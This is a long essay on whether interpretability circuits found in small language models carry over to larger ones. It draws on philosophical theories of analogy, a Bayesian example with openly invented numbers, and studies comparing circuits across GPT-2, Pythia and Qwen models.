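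A one-layer copy of GPT-2 small differs from the original in far fewer ways than Qwen2.5-7B does, so Mill's rule would rank the copy as the better candidate for having the same circuit. But the circuit needs more than one layer, and Qwen2.5-7B, with 28, has enough layers for it. Hesse and Bartha avoid this mistake by asking how each difference affects the connection found in the source model.

### Davies and Russell's determination rule

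Russell (1986), in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction*, imagines a traveller who meets her first Italian. She hears him speak Italian and concludes that all Italians do. She also learns that he is called Giuseppe, but she doesn't conclude that all Italians are called Giuseppe. Each generalisation has one instance in its favour and none against it. She accepts only the first because she knows that people within a country tend to share a language but have different names.

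Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, express this kind of background knowledge as a rule. In their example, two people own 1982 Ford Mustangs of the same version and with the same engine. If one car is worth about $3,500, the other probably is too, but if one is red, the other could be any colour. The cars are equally similar in both inferences, but a car's make, model, year, engine and condition determine its value and not its colour.

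A determination rule has the form

*Q* = *F*(*P*₁, …, *P*ₘ).

Here *Q* is the inferred property, *P*₁ to *P*ₘ are the factors that fix it, and *F* is a function that the arguer doesn't need to know. If the source and the target agree on every factor, they must agree on *Q*. The inference is then deductive, so its conclusion can't be false if its premises are true.

The source is still needed, because the rule alone does not give the value of *Q*. Russell's example is the rule that every car in Japan keeps to the same side of the road, whichever side that is. Someone who knows this rule needs to see only one car to know which side the rest use. The corresponding rule for language models would be that either all transformers of a certain description have S-inhibition heads or none do. Norton would want the stronger fact that all such transformers have them, which would remove the need to study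 GPT-2 small.

### What would fix a network's mechanism?

A true rule of this form is easy to state for neural networks. Let *Q* be the mechanism, and let the factors be the architecture, the training data, the objective, the initialisation (the random weights with which training starts), the size, and every setting of the training procedure, such as the order of the data. Training is a computation, and Davies and Russell list a program's input and output as an example of determination. If two training runs match in everything, down to how the hardware rounds numbers, they produce the same network. But the rule then applies only when the target is a duplicate of the source, which leaves nothing to infer.

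A larger model can never satisfy this rule, because it differs in size by definition. It also has more weights, so it can't start from the same initial values. A larger model from the same family may still match the smaller one in its objective, general design and most of its data, which is more than Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-2 small have in common.

The deductive argument is therefore useful only if a shorter or coarser list of factors is enough. Perhaps size matters only because the circuit needs at least four layers, a requirement both models meet. Architecture probably has to stay on the list in some form, because Adhikari's two-head networks learned different methods from the same 60 sequences depending on how the heads were arranged.

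How many similarities are needed also depends on what *Q* is. Across the Pythia models Trott studied, for example, previous-token heads varied much less in when they formed than in where. Design and data may therefore be enough to determine that these heads form, and roughly when, but not where. If so, two models with the same design and data could have them in different places.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who argue by analogy rarely know all the relevant factors. Medical researchers test drugs on animals partly to discover reactions that no theory led them to expect, so they can hardly start with a complete list of relevant factors. Establishing a determination rule is also at least as hard as justifying the original analogy. This objection applies fully to language models, because nobody has a well-supported short list of the factors that matter for them.

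Pietsch offers a test that does not need a complete list. A prediction by analogy holds if the differences between source and target, taken together, are causally irrelevant to the inferred property, given everything the two have in common. The differences are considered together because two that each matter may cancel out. Someone can show that a light switch is irrelevant to a lamp by flipping the switch, keeping everything else that could matter the same, and seeing that the lamp stays on. Similarly, training two models that differ only in size and finding the mechanism in both would show that size is irrelevant for that design, that data and that range of sizes. A much larger model might still be different.

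Some rules have a few exceptions, such as the rule that nationality determines native language. In *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988), Davies proposed a statistical counterpart to determination, called uniformity. For most claims about circuits, though, researchers are unsure whether even a loose rule holds, and they have to find out from the same models they use as sources.

### An example with invented numbers

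A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this learning could work. A researcher wants to know whether an unexamined model has mechanism *M*, such as the use of S-inhibition heads. She assigns a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that some common cause in design or training gives all models in its family the same mechanism for the task. If so, there is a 0.3 chance that the shared mechanism is *M*. If not, each model independently has a 0.3 chance of acquiring *M*. Before she examines any of the models, each therefore has a 0.3 probability of having *M*.

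She then examines *n* models from the family and finds *M* in all of them. The chance of this result was 0.3 if the family shares a mechanism and 0.3ⁿ if it does not. The probability that the next model has *M* is

(0.3 + 0.3ⁿ⁺¹) / (0.3 + 0.3ⁿ).

After one source model, this is 0.39/0.6, or 0.65. After two it is 0.84, and after three it is 0.94.

Finding *M* in the first model does not help her decide whether the family shares a mechanism, since *M* was equally likely to turn up either way. It raises the probability of finding *M* in the next model only because, if the family shares a mechanism, she now knows which one. The second model is the first test of sharing, and finding *M* there raises the probability of sharing from 0.5 to 0.77. Finding it in the third model raises that probability to 0.92. If the third model had lacked *M*, she could have ruled out a single shared mechanism, and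 the probability of finding *M* in the next model would have dropped back to 0.3.

Suppose that the target belongs to another family and has a 0.5 chance of sharing the first family's common cause. If it does, she can treat it as another member of the first family; otherwise, its chance of having *M* is still 0.3. After three source models, the probability that it has *M* is 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.62. Even if she examined a thousand members of the first family, the probability could not exceed 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.65, which is no higher than she would get from a single source model if the target were in the same family.

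She does better if she chooses her sources from different families. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that all families behave like one large family and a 0.5 chance that they behave independently. The last column of the table shows the results when each source model comes from a different family and none comes from the target's family.

| Source models found to have *M* | Target in the same family as all sources | Target in another family, sources all from one family | Target in another family, each source from a different family |
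|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Limit as the number grows | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |

Two models from two families give a probability of 0.67, more than any number of models from one family can provide, which illustrates Keynes's advice to vary the eggs. After three successes in one family, the researcher is already fairly sure that the family is uniform, and that is all another model from it would test. A model from a different family tests whether the common cause extends beyond the first.

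However, the source models have to differ in the respect that is in doubt. If the researcher is unsure whether the cause still operates in much larger models, studying small models from ten families won't help her. Let *s* be the probability that the cause does still operate. Then the probability that a large model has *M* can't exceed *s* + 0.3(1 − *s*), however many small models she examines. If *s* is 0.5, the limit is again 0.65, and only source models of different sizes can raise it.

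### Published Bayesian analyses

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed a rule that depends much more on numbers. In the form that Pietsch presents, the probability that the next individual has a property is

(*k* + *λγ*) / (*n* + *λ*),

where *k* of the *n* individuals examined so far have it, *γ* is the starting probability, and *λ* is how many imaginary observations that starting probability is worth. With *γ* at 0.3 and *λ* at 1, the results after one, two and three successes are 0.65, 0.77 and 0.83. They continue towards 1 whichever family the next model belongs to, because the rule gives every instance the same weight. Carnap did add an adjustment for analogy, but he considered it small and thought that it could be ignored once there were many instances.

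Keynes's view that only varied instances help suits neural networks better, but it must be qualified because researchers often don't know which differences are relevant. This is why a second model from the same family is valuable in the invented example.

Keynes also tried to prove that known similarities make the conclusion of an analogy more probable. He assumed that an object's properties fall into a finite number of independent groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his proof works only if there are no known differences. Hesse pointed out that if there is a significant known difference, the similarities don't raise the probability. Since a small model and a larger one always differ in size, Keynes's proof is little help here.

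A closer parallel to the invented example comes from physics. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off thermal radiation, but nobody has observed this. Equations like those he used also describe sound in a fluid that flows inward faster than sound can travel out, and they predict similar radiation made of sound. Physicists can build such systems, called dumb holes, in a laboratory. In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) ask whether detecting the radiation in a dumb hole would support Hawking's prediction about black holes.

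They argue that a successful experiment would support the prediction about black holes if both predictions depend on a shared assumption, *X*. Here, *X* is the assumption that physics at extremely high frequencies hardly affects the radiation. A successful experiment makes *X* more probable, which in turn makes the prediction about black holes more probable. The matching equations provide no support by themselves, and physicists who were already certain of *X* would learn nothing about black holes from the experiment.

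Dardashti and colleagues point out that such experiments produce new observations, so Bartha's objection that an analogy adds no new evidence does not apply to them. The objection also does not apply when a researcher examines another source model, because each one provides new observations.

Dardashti and colleagues also prove that the support has a limit. Let *x* be the initial probability of *X*, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the probabilities of the claim about the target if *X* is true and if it is false. However many kinds of analogue experiment succeed, the probability of that claim can't rise by more than

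(1 − *x*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀).

The probability starts at *xm*₁ + (1 − *x*)*m*₀ and can rise no higher than *m*₁. In one of their illustrations, three or four successes bring it close to that limit if *x* is above 0.5. The limit of 0.65 in the invented example arises in the same way. There, *X* is the claim that the source family shares *M*, and *m*₁ is 0.65, the probability that a model from another family has *M* if *X* is true.

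Their limit applies even though the experiments use very different materials, because something unique to black holes might prevent them from radiating. The last column of the table has no such limit only because the example assumed that the common cause operates either in every family or in none. A real target may have a peculiarity that no source shares, so the support from varied sources can be limited too.

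They also prove that if *X* starts out more likely than not and other things are equal, a success in a system that physicists understand less well gives more support than one in a better-understood system. By their reasoning, superfluid helium-3 would be a better choice for an experiment than an ultracold gas known as a Bose–Einstein condensate. For language models, this suggests looking for *M* in a model where researchers are least confident of finding it, such as one with an unusual way of handling position.

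*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) rejects the whole approach, arguing that these experiments can confirm only the model of the source system. As one reason for doubt, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Crowther and colleagues' point that nobody knows whether the theory behind Hawking's calculation describes black holes. The argument by analogy is stronger for language models, because nobody doubts that Qwen2.5-7B is a transformer trained to predict text, and researchers can eventually look inside it.

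The critics are right, though, that the calculation can't justify its starting assumption. The researcher in the example assumed a 0.5 chance that the other family was subject to the same cause, and all her conclusions about that family depended on this number. Dardashti and colleagues accept that their first theorem shows only that the reasoning is consistent.

Russell suggests where support for such a number could come from. He requires a background regularity to have instances besides the generalisation it is meant to support. The traveller in Italy has such instances because she knows about languages in other countries. For the IOI circuit, the instances would have to be other mechanisms that researchers have already traced in both small and large models.

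## When do two networks share a mechanism?

The researcher in the invented example could always tell whether a model had mechanism *M*, but real researchers have no agreed way to do this. GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B have different numbers of heads and layers, so researchers have to decide how similar two mechanisms must be, and in what respects, to count as the same. A looser standard makes the inference from source to target more likely to be correct but less informative, just as, for Keynes, a less comprehensive conclusion is more probable.

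### Trott's five axes

No two brains are identical either, but neuroscientists still make general claims about them by comparing cells' functions, genes, timing and connections. Trott follows their example and proposes five respects, or axes, in which mechanisms in two networks can correspond:

- Function: removing the mechanism changes both models' behaviour in a similar way.
- Position: its parts sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth, such as halfway up the stack.
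- Development: it forms at a similar point in training.
- Relation: its parts interact with other parts in a similar way, as induction heads do with previous-token heads.
- Configuration: its weights occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

The relational axis is closest to Hesse's vertical relations because it concerns connections within each network. Trott considers function the only strictly necessary axis, since different systems often do the same job in different ways. But he thinks each match on another axis makes it more reasonable to call two mechanisms the same. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (2025), a plain-language account of this work, Trott says he knows of no test of the configurational axis, even for induction heads.

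His experiment on previous-token heads compared development and position. For each head, he averaged the share of attention that goes from a token to the one just before it:

*R* = [*A*(2, 1) + *A*(3, 2) + … + *A*(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1).

Here *A*(*i*, *j*) is the share of attention that the head directs from token *i* to token *j* in a sentence of *n* tokens. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1. Trott computed these scores on ten English stories for nine copies each of Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, and tracked the highest score in each copy through training.

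The highest scores stayed low at first and then climbed steeply. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two copies of the same size and 0.95 for two copies of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads reached higher scores.

These correlations probably overstate the agreement. Most of the checkpoints come from the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, before the heads had fully formed. Two curves that are flat for most of the checkpoints will correlate strongly even if one rises later than the other. A single curve that Trott fitted to all the models is better evidence of shared timing. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores and put the start of the rise between steps 512 and 2,000.

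The heads' position was much less consistent. Even among copies of Pythia 14M, which has only six layers, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others.

Trott measured only where heads attend. He calls this measure purely behavioural and says that establishing the heads' function would require a causal intervention, such as ablation. His experiment therefore doesn't cover the one axis he considers necessary, and Xu's result for Pythia 1B shows why that matters.

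### Comparing algorithms without identifying them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test for comparing two models without first working out what algorithm each one follows, which is normally necessary. In the paper, an interpretation is a description of a model's algorithm, and an implementation of it is any model that fits the description. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

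Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample. They find parts of a model that don't matter for the task and alter them. The altered model should still follow the same algorithm, so it counts as another implementation. Their procedure, called Congruity, uses such variants as follows:

1. Make two variants of model A and two variants of model B.
2. Run them on the same inputs and record their internal activations.
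3. Take one variant of A and measure its distance from the other variant of A and from a variant of B. Score 1 if the other variant of A is at least as close, and 0 if the variant of B is closer.
4. Do the same starting from a variant of B.
5. Repeat all this *n* times, add up the scores to get *s*, and calculate 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

The procedure fits the linear map that best converts one variant's activations into the other's, then fits a second map in the opposite direction. The distance between the two variants is the larger of the two errors.

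If A and B follow the same algorithm, a variant of A should be as close to B's variants as to its own sibling, so the sibling should win about half of the 2*n* comparisons. Then *s*/*n* and the result are both about 1. If the sibling always wins, *s*/*n* is 2 and the result is 0. If the sibling wins 15 of 20 comparisons over ten rounds, the result is 1 − |1.5 − 1|, or 0.5.

### Testing Congruity

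Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task for which they knew the algorithms. They wrote six programs to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first and then make different checks, such as whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting.

Researchers converted each of six programs into a transformer and, for each program, trained 100 varied models with two to six layers to follow the same steps. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone would hardly have distinguished them. Congruity was high between models that followed the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding programs, so it also gave some indication of how different the algorithms were.

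They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters on IOI. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of only those heads outside its IOI circuit with the same heads' outputs on a sentence in which John and Mary had swapped roles. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. Earlier circuit studies had likewise found one circuit across Pythia models and a different one in GPT-2 models.

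Within each family, the average of 0.92 corresponds to the sibling winning only about 54% of comparisons. This is striking because the sibling shares most of its weights with the variant and might be expected to win nearly every time. The shared weights also make the low figure between families weaker evidence of different algorithms. GPT-2 and Pythia models also differ in their training data, tokenizer and design, any of which could make their activations less alike. The list-checking models don't show how much these differences matter, because none of them learned from natural text.

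There were exceptions. Pythia 160M had unusually high congruity with GPT-2 medium, as did Pythia 410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that similar name-mover heads might be the reason, but they don't know.

### What Congruity leaves open

The IOI comparison relied on circuits that other researchers had already located in both families. Sun and Toneva reply that their method doesn't need a complete, minimal circuit. It needs only a set of parts that are individually unimportant, which they say existing patching methods find quickly. But a part that seems unimportant on its own can still matter when others are missing. For example, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small do little until someone removes the main name movers. Researchers also still have to experiment on Qwen2.5-7B before applying Congruity to it, so the test can check an inference about the model but can't replace examining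 it.

A high score also doesn't show which algorithm the models share. If GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.9, the researcher would still need a good explanation of how GPT-2 small picks the name to say anything about how Qwen2.5-7B does.

Two results that Sun and Toneva prove show how far similar activations can support a claim of equivalence. Let *D* be the distance between the two interpretations' sets of implementations, which is zero if they are fully equivalent, and let *d* be the distance between the models' activations. Under their assumptions,

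(*d* − *e*) / (*L* + 1) ≤ *D* ≤ *d* + *e* + 2*w* + *k*₁ + *k*₂.

The term *e* allows for differences between the models' outputs and for imperfect linear relations between activations and outputs. *L* limits how much a small change in a circuit can alter the activations, and *w* is the error in recovering the relevant parts of the circuit from those activations. The left side means that if the activations differ enough, the interpretations must also differ.

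The terms *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the largest distances between any two implementations of the same interpretation. Implementations of a vague interpretation vary widely, so these terms are large and similar activations guarantee very little. For example, "Suppress the repeated name somehow" allows more varied implementations than an interpretation that mentions S-inhibition heads.

Sun and Toneva also prove that if two models give the same outputs on a task, they are equivalent at some level of description. At the most abstract level, both turn the same inputs into the same outputs. A claim that two models use the same algorithm therefore has to specify the level of description.

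### Several explanations of one network

All of these comparisons assume that researchers know the mechanism in the source. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's usual standards single out one explanation of one network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

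Researchers found 85 circuits that could each do the task perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in 536 consistent ways.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Many algorithms compute XOR, including "*A* or *B*, but not both" and "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*". They tested only two, and both fitted. In all, they found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to neurons so that changing a step always had the same effect as changing the matching neurons.

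The number of explanations grew with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

On the other hand, training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations than their size suggests. Extending the XOR result to language models is itself an argument by analogy from a small network. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the large differences, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

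They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If the aim is to predict or control one network, any explanation that makes this possible may be good enough. Inferring something about another network requires more, because two explanations that fit the source equally well can imply different things about the target. In Bartha's terms, they can have different critical factors, so a difference between the networks might undermine an argument based on one explanation but not an argument based on the other.

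Sun and Toneva designed their definition partly in response to this result. They compare whole sets of implementations because two different circuits can implement the same algorithm.

### Different circuits with one mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) later found something similar in real language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main task, a model reads five words followed by a target word, then ten distracting words, then the first five words again, and has to predict the target. Four versions of the task used words from different frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and a fifth used a natural mixture. The rule was the same in all five versions.

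They extracted circuits with ACDC, an automated method that tests the connections between components one at a time and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. They ran it three times for each version and model, producing 75 circuits. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were consistently bigger. In all five models, circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. These differences alone do not establish that the models copy rare and common words differently.

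Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the differences did by adding the connections that ACDC had selected for only one version to the connections common to all five. The added connections improved accuracy on the other versions 81% to 97% as much as on the version they were selected for. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections selected in at least three of the five versions were enough to recover at least 99% of circuit performance.

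Another experiment copied the model's internal state from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the copied state's target at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

Much of the variation came from the extraction method. In Pythia 1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs on the same band. Yet across the five models, circuits performed about equally well on data from each other's runs. When several connections can do the same job, small differences in the data can determine which ones ACDC keeps. So comparing a single circuit from the source network with a single circuit from the target network could make one shared mechanism look like two different ones.

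To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Ablation showed that six of the trained models used separate components for the two rules. In these six, the overlap between circuits (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) averaged 0.79 for the same rule and 0.21 for different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

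Connections also carried over well between bands in a smaller repetition with subject–verb agreement, but the difference in circuit size did not recur. The experiments didn't test for differences at particular token positions or among features inside a component, so the models could still process rare words differently at those levels.

How researchers test a circuit also affects the result. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, including connections the circuit leaves out. In Pythia 1.4B, doing this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five versions by 85 percentage points. Wang and colleagues' 87% for the IOI circuit came from keeping whole heads, so it is evidence about those heads rather than the particular connections between them.

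### One task with several mechanisms

The opposite mistake is to treat several mechanisms as one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes a circuit extracted from Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mix of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The circuit's faithfulness, where 1 matches the full model, was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. But the circuit extracted using only addition scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the one extracted using only box questions scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit had combined parts of both, which its high scores did not reveal.

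A model may also use several mechanisms for one task. In a comparison of 136 pairs of task variants, across GPT-2 small and two models of seven to eight billion parameters, circuits carried over in both directions in 43 pairs, in one direction in 86, and in neither direction in seven. For the box task in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

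IOI was among the less uniform tasks. Its variants changed details such as the number of people, the syntax, or the use of letters instead of names. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants carried over in both directions, and one pair failed in both. GPT-2 small may therefore have more than one IOI mechanism, which is a problem for anyone who wants to project "the IOI mechanism" onto a larger model.

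The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret, because one variant may use everything the other uses and something more, or the two mechanisms may only partly overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a one-way effect without any sign of separate mechanisms. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. They attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. That explanation doesn't apply directly to the 136 pairs, where all the circuits contained the same fraction of the model's connections, but the Pythia result is a reason not to count every one-way failure as a second mechanism.

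*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* proposes grouping prompts before looking for circuits. For each prompt, its method estimates how much every connection contributes to the answer, then clusters prompts with similar estimates. In all seven pairs that had failed in both directions, the clustering largely separated the two variants. In four of them, circuits from different clusters clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups, so the method is most useful where the differences are already large.

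These findings don't contradict those of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Changing how common the words are doesn't change the copying rule, whereas adding a third person or asking about a later box may require a different computation. Structural differences were also more informative among the 136 pairs than in the copying task. Circuits that failed to transfer in either direction had the lowest median overlap, 0.45, and for the box task in Qwen2.5-7B, overlap and transfer both declined as the positions moved further apart. But median overlap was almost the same for circuits that transferred in both directions (0.54) and in only one (0.55), so overlap alone can't show whether two circuits share a mechanism.

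### Choosing a test

The right test depends on which claim a researcher wants to make about the target.

| Claim | Suitable test | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A head in the target does the same job | Ablate or patch the heads in both models and compare the effects | Similar attention patterns |
| The mechanism forms at the same time or depth | Compare checkpoints or layers across several copies of each model | One copy of each model |
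| The same kinds of heads are connected | Extract several circuits from each model and see whether they differ more between models than within one | One circuit from each model |
| The target follows the same algorithm | Change the same intermediate step in both models and compare the answers, or use Congruity | Equally accurate answers |
| One mechanism handles the whole task | Test circuits from each variant of the task on the others | High faithfulness on a mixed set of prompts |

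Claims about algorithms need the most care, because Méloux and colleagues found that more than one algorithm can pass an intervention test perfectly. A researcher should therefore choose a test on which the likely rival algorithms would give different results. For IOI, one rival to GPT-2 small's method is the cancellation Adhikari found, which removes the wrong name after copying it rather than before. It would help to measure what the copying heads in Qwen2.5-7B write into the residual stream, and then ablate the heads that seem to suppress the repeated name. The researcher should run both checks separately on each prompt variant, in both models.

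## Do circuits recur in larger models of the same family?

Comparing models from the same family nearly isolates the effect of size, although the models can still differ in shape. Pythia 1B, for example, has fewer layers than the smaller Pythia 410M (16 versus 24) and fewer heads per layer (8 versus 16).

The usual starting point is three studies from 2023 and 2024. Two of them traced circuits only in models with fewer than three billion parameters. By 2026 researchers had run related tests on models with up to 72 billion.

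### From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the IOI analysis on GPT-2 medium, which has about 355 million parameters, three times as many as GPT-2 small. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change to one head reach only chosen later components, such as the queries of the name movers. They found all the kinds of head that Wang and colleagues had described, working in the same order.

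However, one head had a different effect in the larger model. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name. In GPT-2 medium, the corresponding head attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit instead, which helps the model choose the correct name. This head contributed more to the logit difference than any other. Anyone inferring its role from GPT-2 small would have expected it to hurt performance.

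Merullo and colleagues then used the IOI circuit to explain errors on another task, Colored Objects. A prompt might mention a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's colour. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but its answer was correct only 49.6% of the time.

"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" compared the most important 2% of attention heads for each of two tasks in GPT-2 medium and found that 25 of 32 (78%) were the same. Because both tasks were run on the same model, this figure doesn't measure how much of the circuit GPT-2 medium shares with GPT-2 small.

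The main difference was in the S-inhibition heads, which on Colored Objects spread their attention over all the colours and gave no useful signal. If these heads could influence the name movers as they do in IOI, making them attend to the wrong colours should shift the name movers' attention to the right one. Merullo and colleagues tested this by forcing three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. As predicted, the name movers attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

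This is good evidence that a mechanism found in a small model can yield correct predictions about a larger one, even on a new task. It isn't a practical repair, because the experimenters had to know which colours were wrong. Part of the gain is unsurprising. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to wrong answers was bound to help. That change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads is a better test of the IOI mechanism, because they work mainly by redirecting other heads. This raised accuracy to 81.5%.

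Merullo and colleagues also briefly examined GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, looking only at the heads that affect the output directly. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. The roles still persisted in GPT-2 XL, where four of the leading IOI heads acted as movers on both tasks.

### Stable algorithms and changing heads in Pythia

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. They used four tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and completing a year so that it is later than one already mentioned. At each checkpoint they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

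Individual attention heads often changed function during training. In Pythia 160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over that function, and performance stayed much the same.

To find out whether the IOI algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each of its steps depended on the expected heads. They divided the effect of ablating those heads by the effect of ablating every component that could influence the same step. In the last step, name movers and copy-suppression heads (which lower the logit of a word that has already appeared) accounted for more than 70% of the effect. In the earlier steps, the S-inhibition heads and the heads that detect repetition generally accounted for more than 50%. All these shares stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed, in every model from 160 million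 to 2.8 billion parameters.

Pythia 160M's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models' circuits did, so a researcher who used it as the source model would have missed a component. When a score is just above 50%, other heads may also matter almost as much as the expected ones. The last step's score combines name movers with copy-suppression heads, so it doesn't show how much the name movers contribute by themselves. In Pythia 1B, Xu found that ablating the five heads that looked most like name movers improved accuracy, which is compatible with the last step's score if the copy-suppression heads account for most of that score. Tigges and colleagues also counted a head only if ablating it hurt performance, whereas Xu chose heads by where they attend.

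The high congruity scores within the GPT-2 and Pythia families are consistent with the algorithm persisting. But Tigges and colleagues warn that their tasks were simple enough for small models, and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Research on how models remember pairings, such as that Ann loves pie, gives this warning some support. Earlier studies of short lists found that models look up the name by its position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that position becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists. All nine models they examined supplement it with two other mechanisms, so a circuit taken from short lists would be incomplete.

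### The position and number of heads

*Architecture, Not Scale* reports which head matters most for IOI in six models. In Pythia, that head was in layer 8 of 12 at 160 million parameters, layer 12 of 24 at 1.4 billion and layer 16 of 32 at 6.9 billion, with layers numbered from zero. The layer number doubled, but the relative depth stayed between a half and two thirds. In Qwen2.5, the most important head was in the last layer at 0.5 billion parameters but in the first layer at 1.5 and 7 billion, so a prediction from the smallest model would have placed it at the wrong end of the larger ones.

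The first-layer heads may do some early, general processing rather than belong to a mechanism for choosing names. In the same two models, *Architecture, Not Scale* found that ablating these heads also removed more than 90% of accuracy on factual questions, such as naming the capital of France. The control for IOI ablated heads from middle layers, so it doesn't rule out general processing in the first layer.

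*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traces how models write information to an external memory and read it back, and it found a pattern closer to Pythia's. Features that both operations use were in layers 18–27 of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and layers 37–39 of one with 14 billion, both near the end of the stack. Relative depth is therefore a better guide than layer number to where such features will be in a larger model, though the Qwen2.5 result shows that it can fail badly.

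Tigges and colleagues found that circuits tend to have more components in larger models, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.90 depending on the task. Parameter count may not be the reason, since circuit size seems to depend partly on how many components a model has, which need not increase with its parameters. In the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, the circuit used to set the extraction threshold had about 440 connections in Pythia 70M and about 2,100 in Pythia 1.4B, although its share of all connections fell from 33% to 2.6%. But it had about 3,500 connections in Pythia 410M and only about 940 in Pythia 1B, which has more parameters but a third as many heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) likewise reports 11 heads in the induction circuit of Pythia 410M and three in that of Pythia 1B.

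### A task that small models cannot do

Some abilities appear only in larger models, so there is no small circuit to start from. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied such a case in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. On multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D, Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. It scored slightly higher, 32%, when tested on the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't match an answer to its letter.

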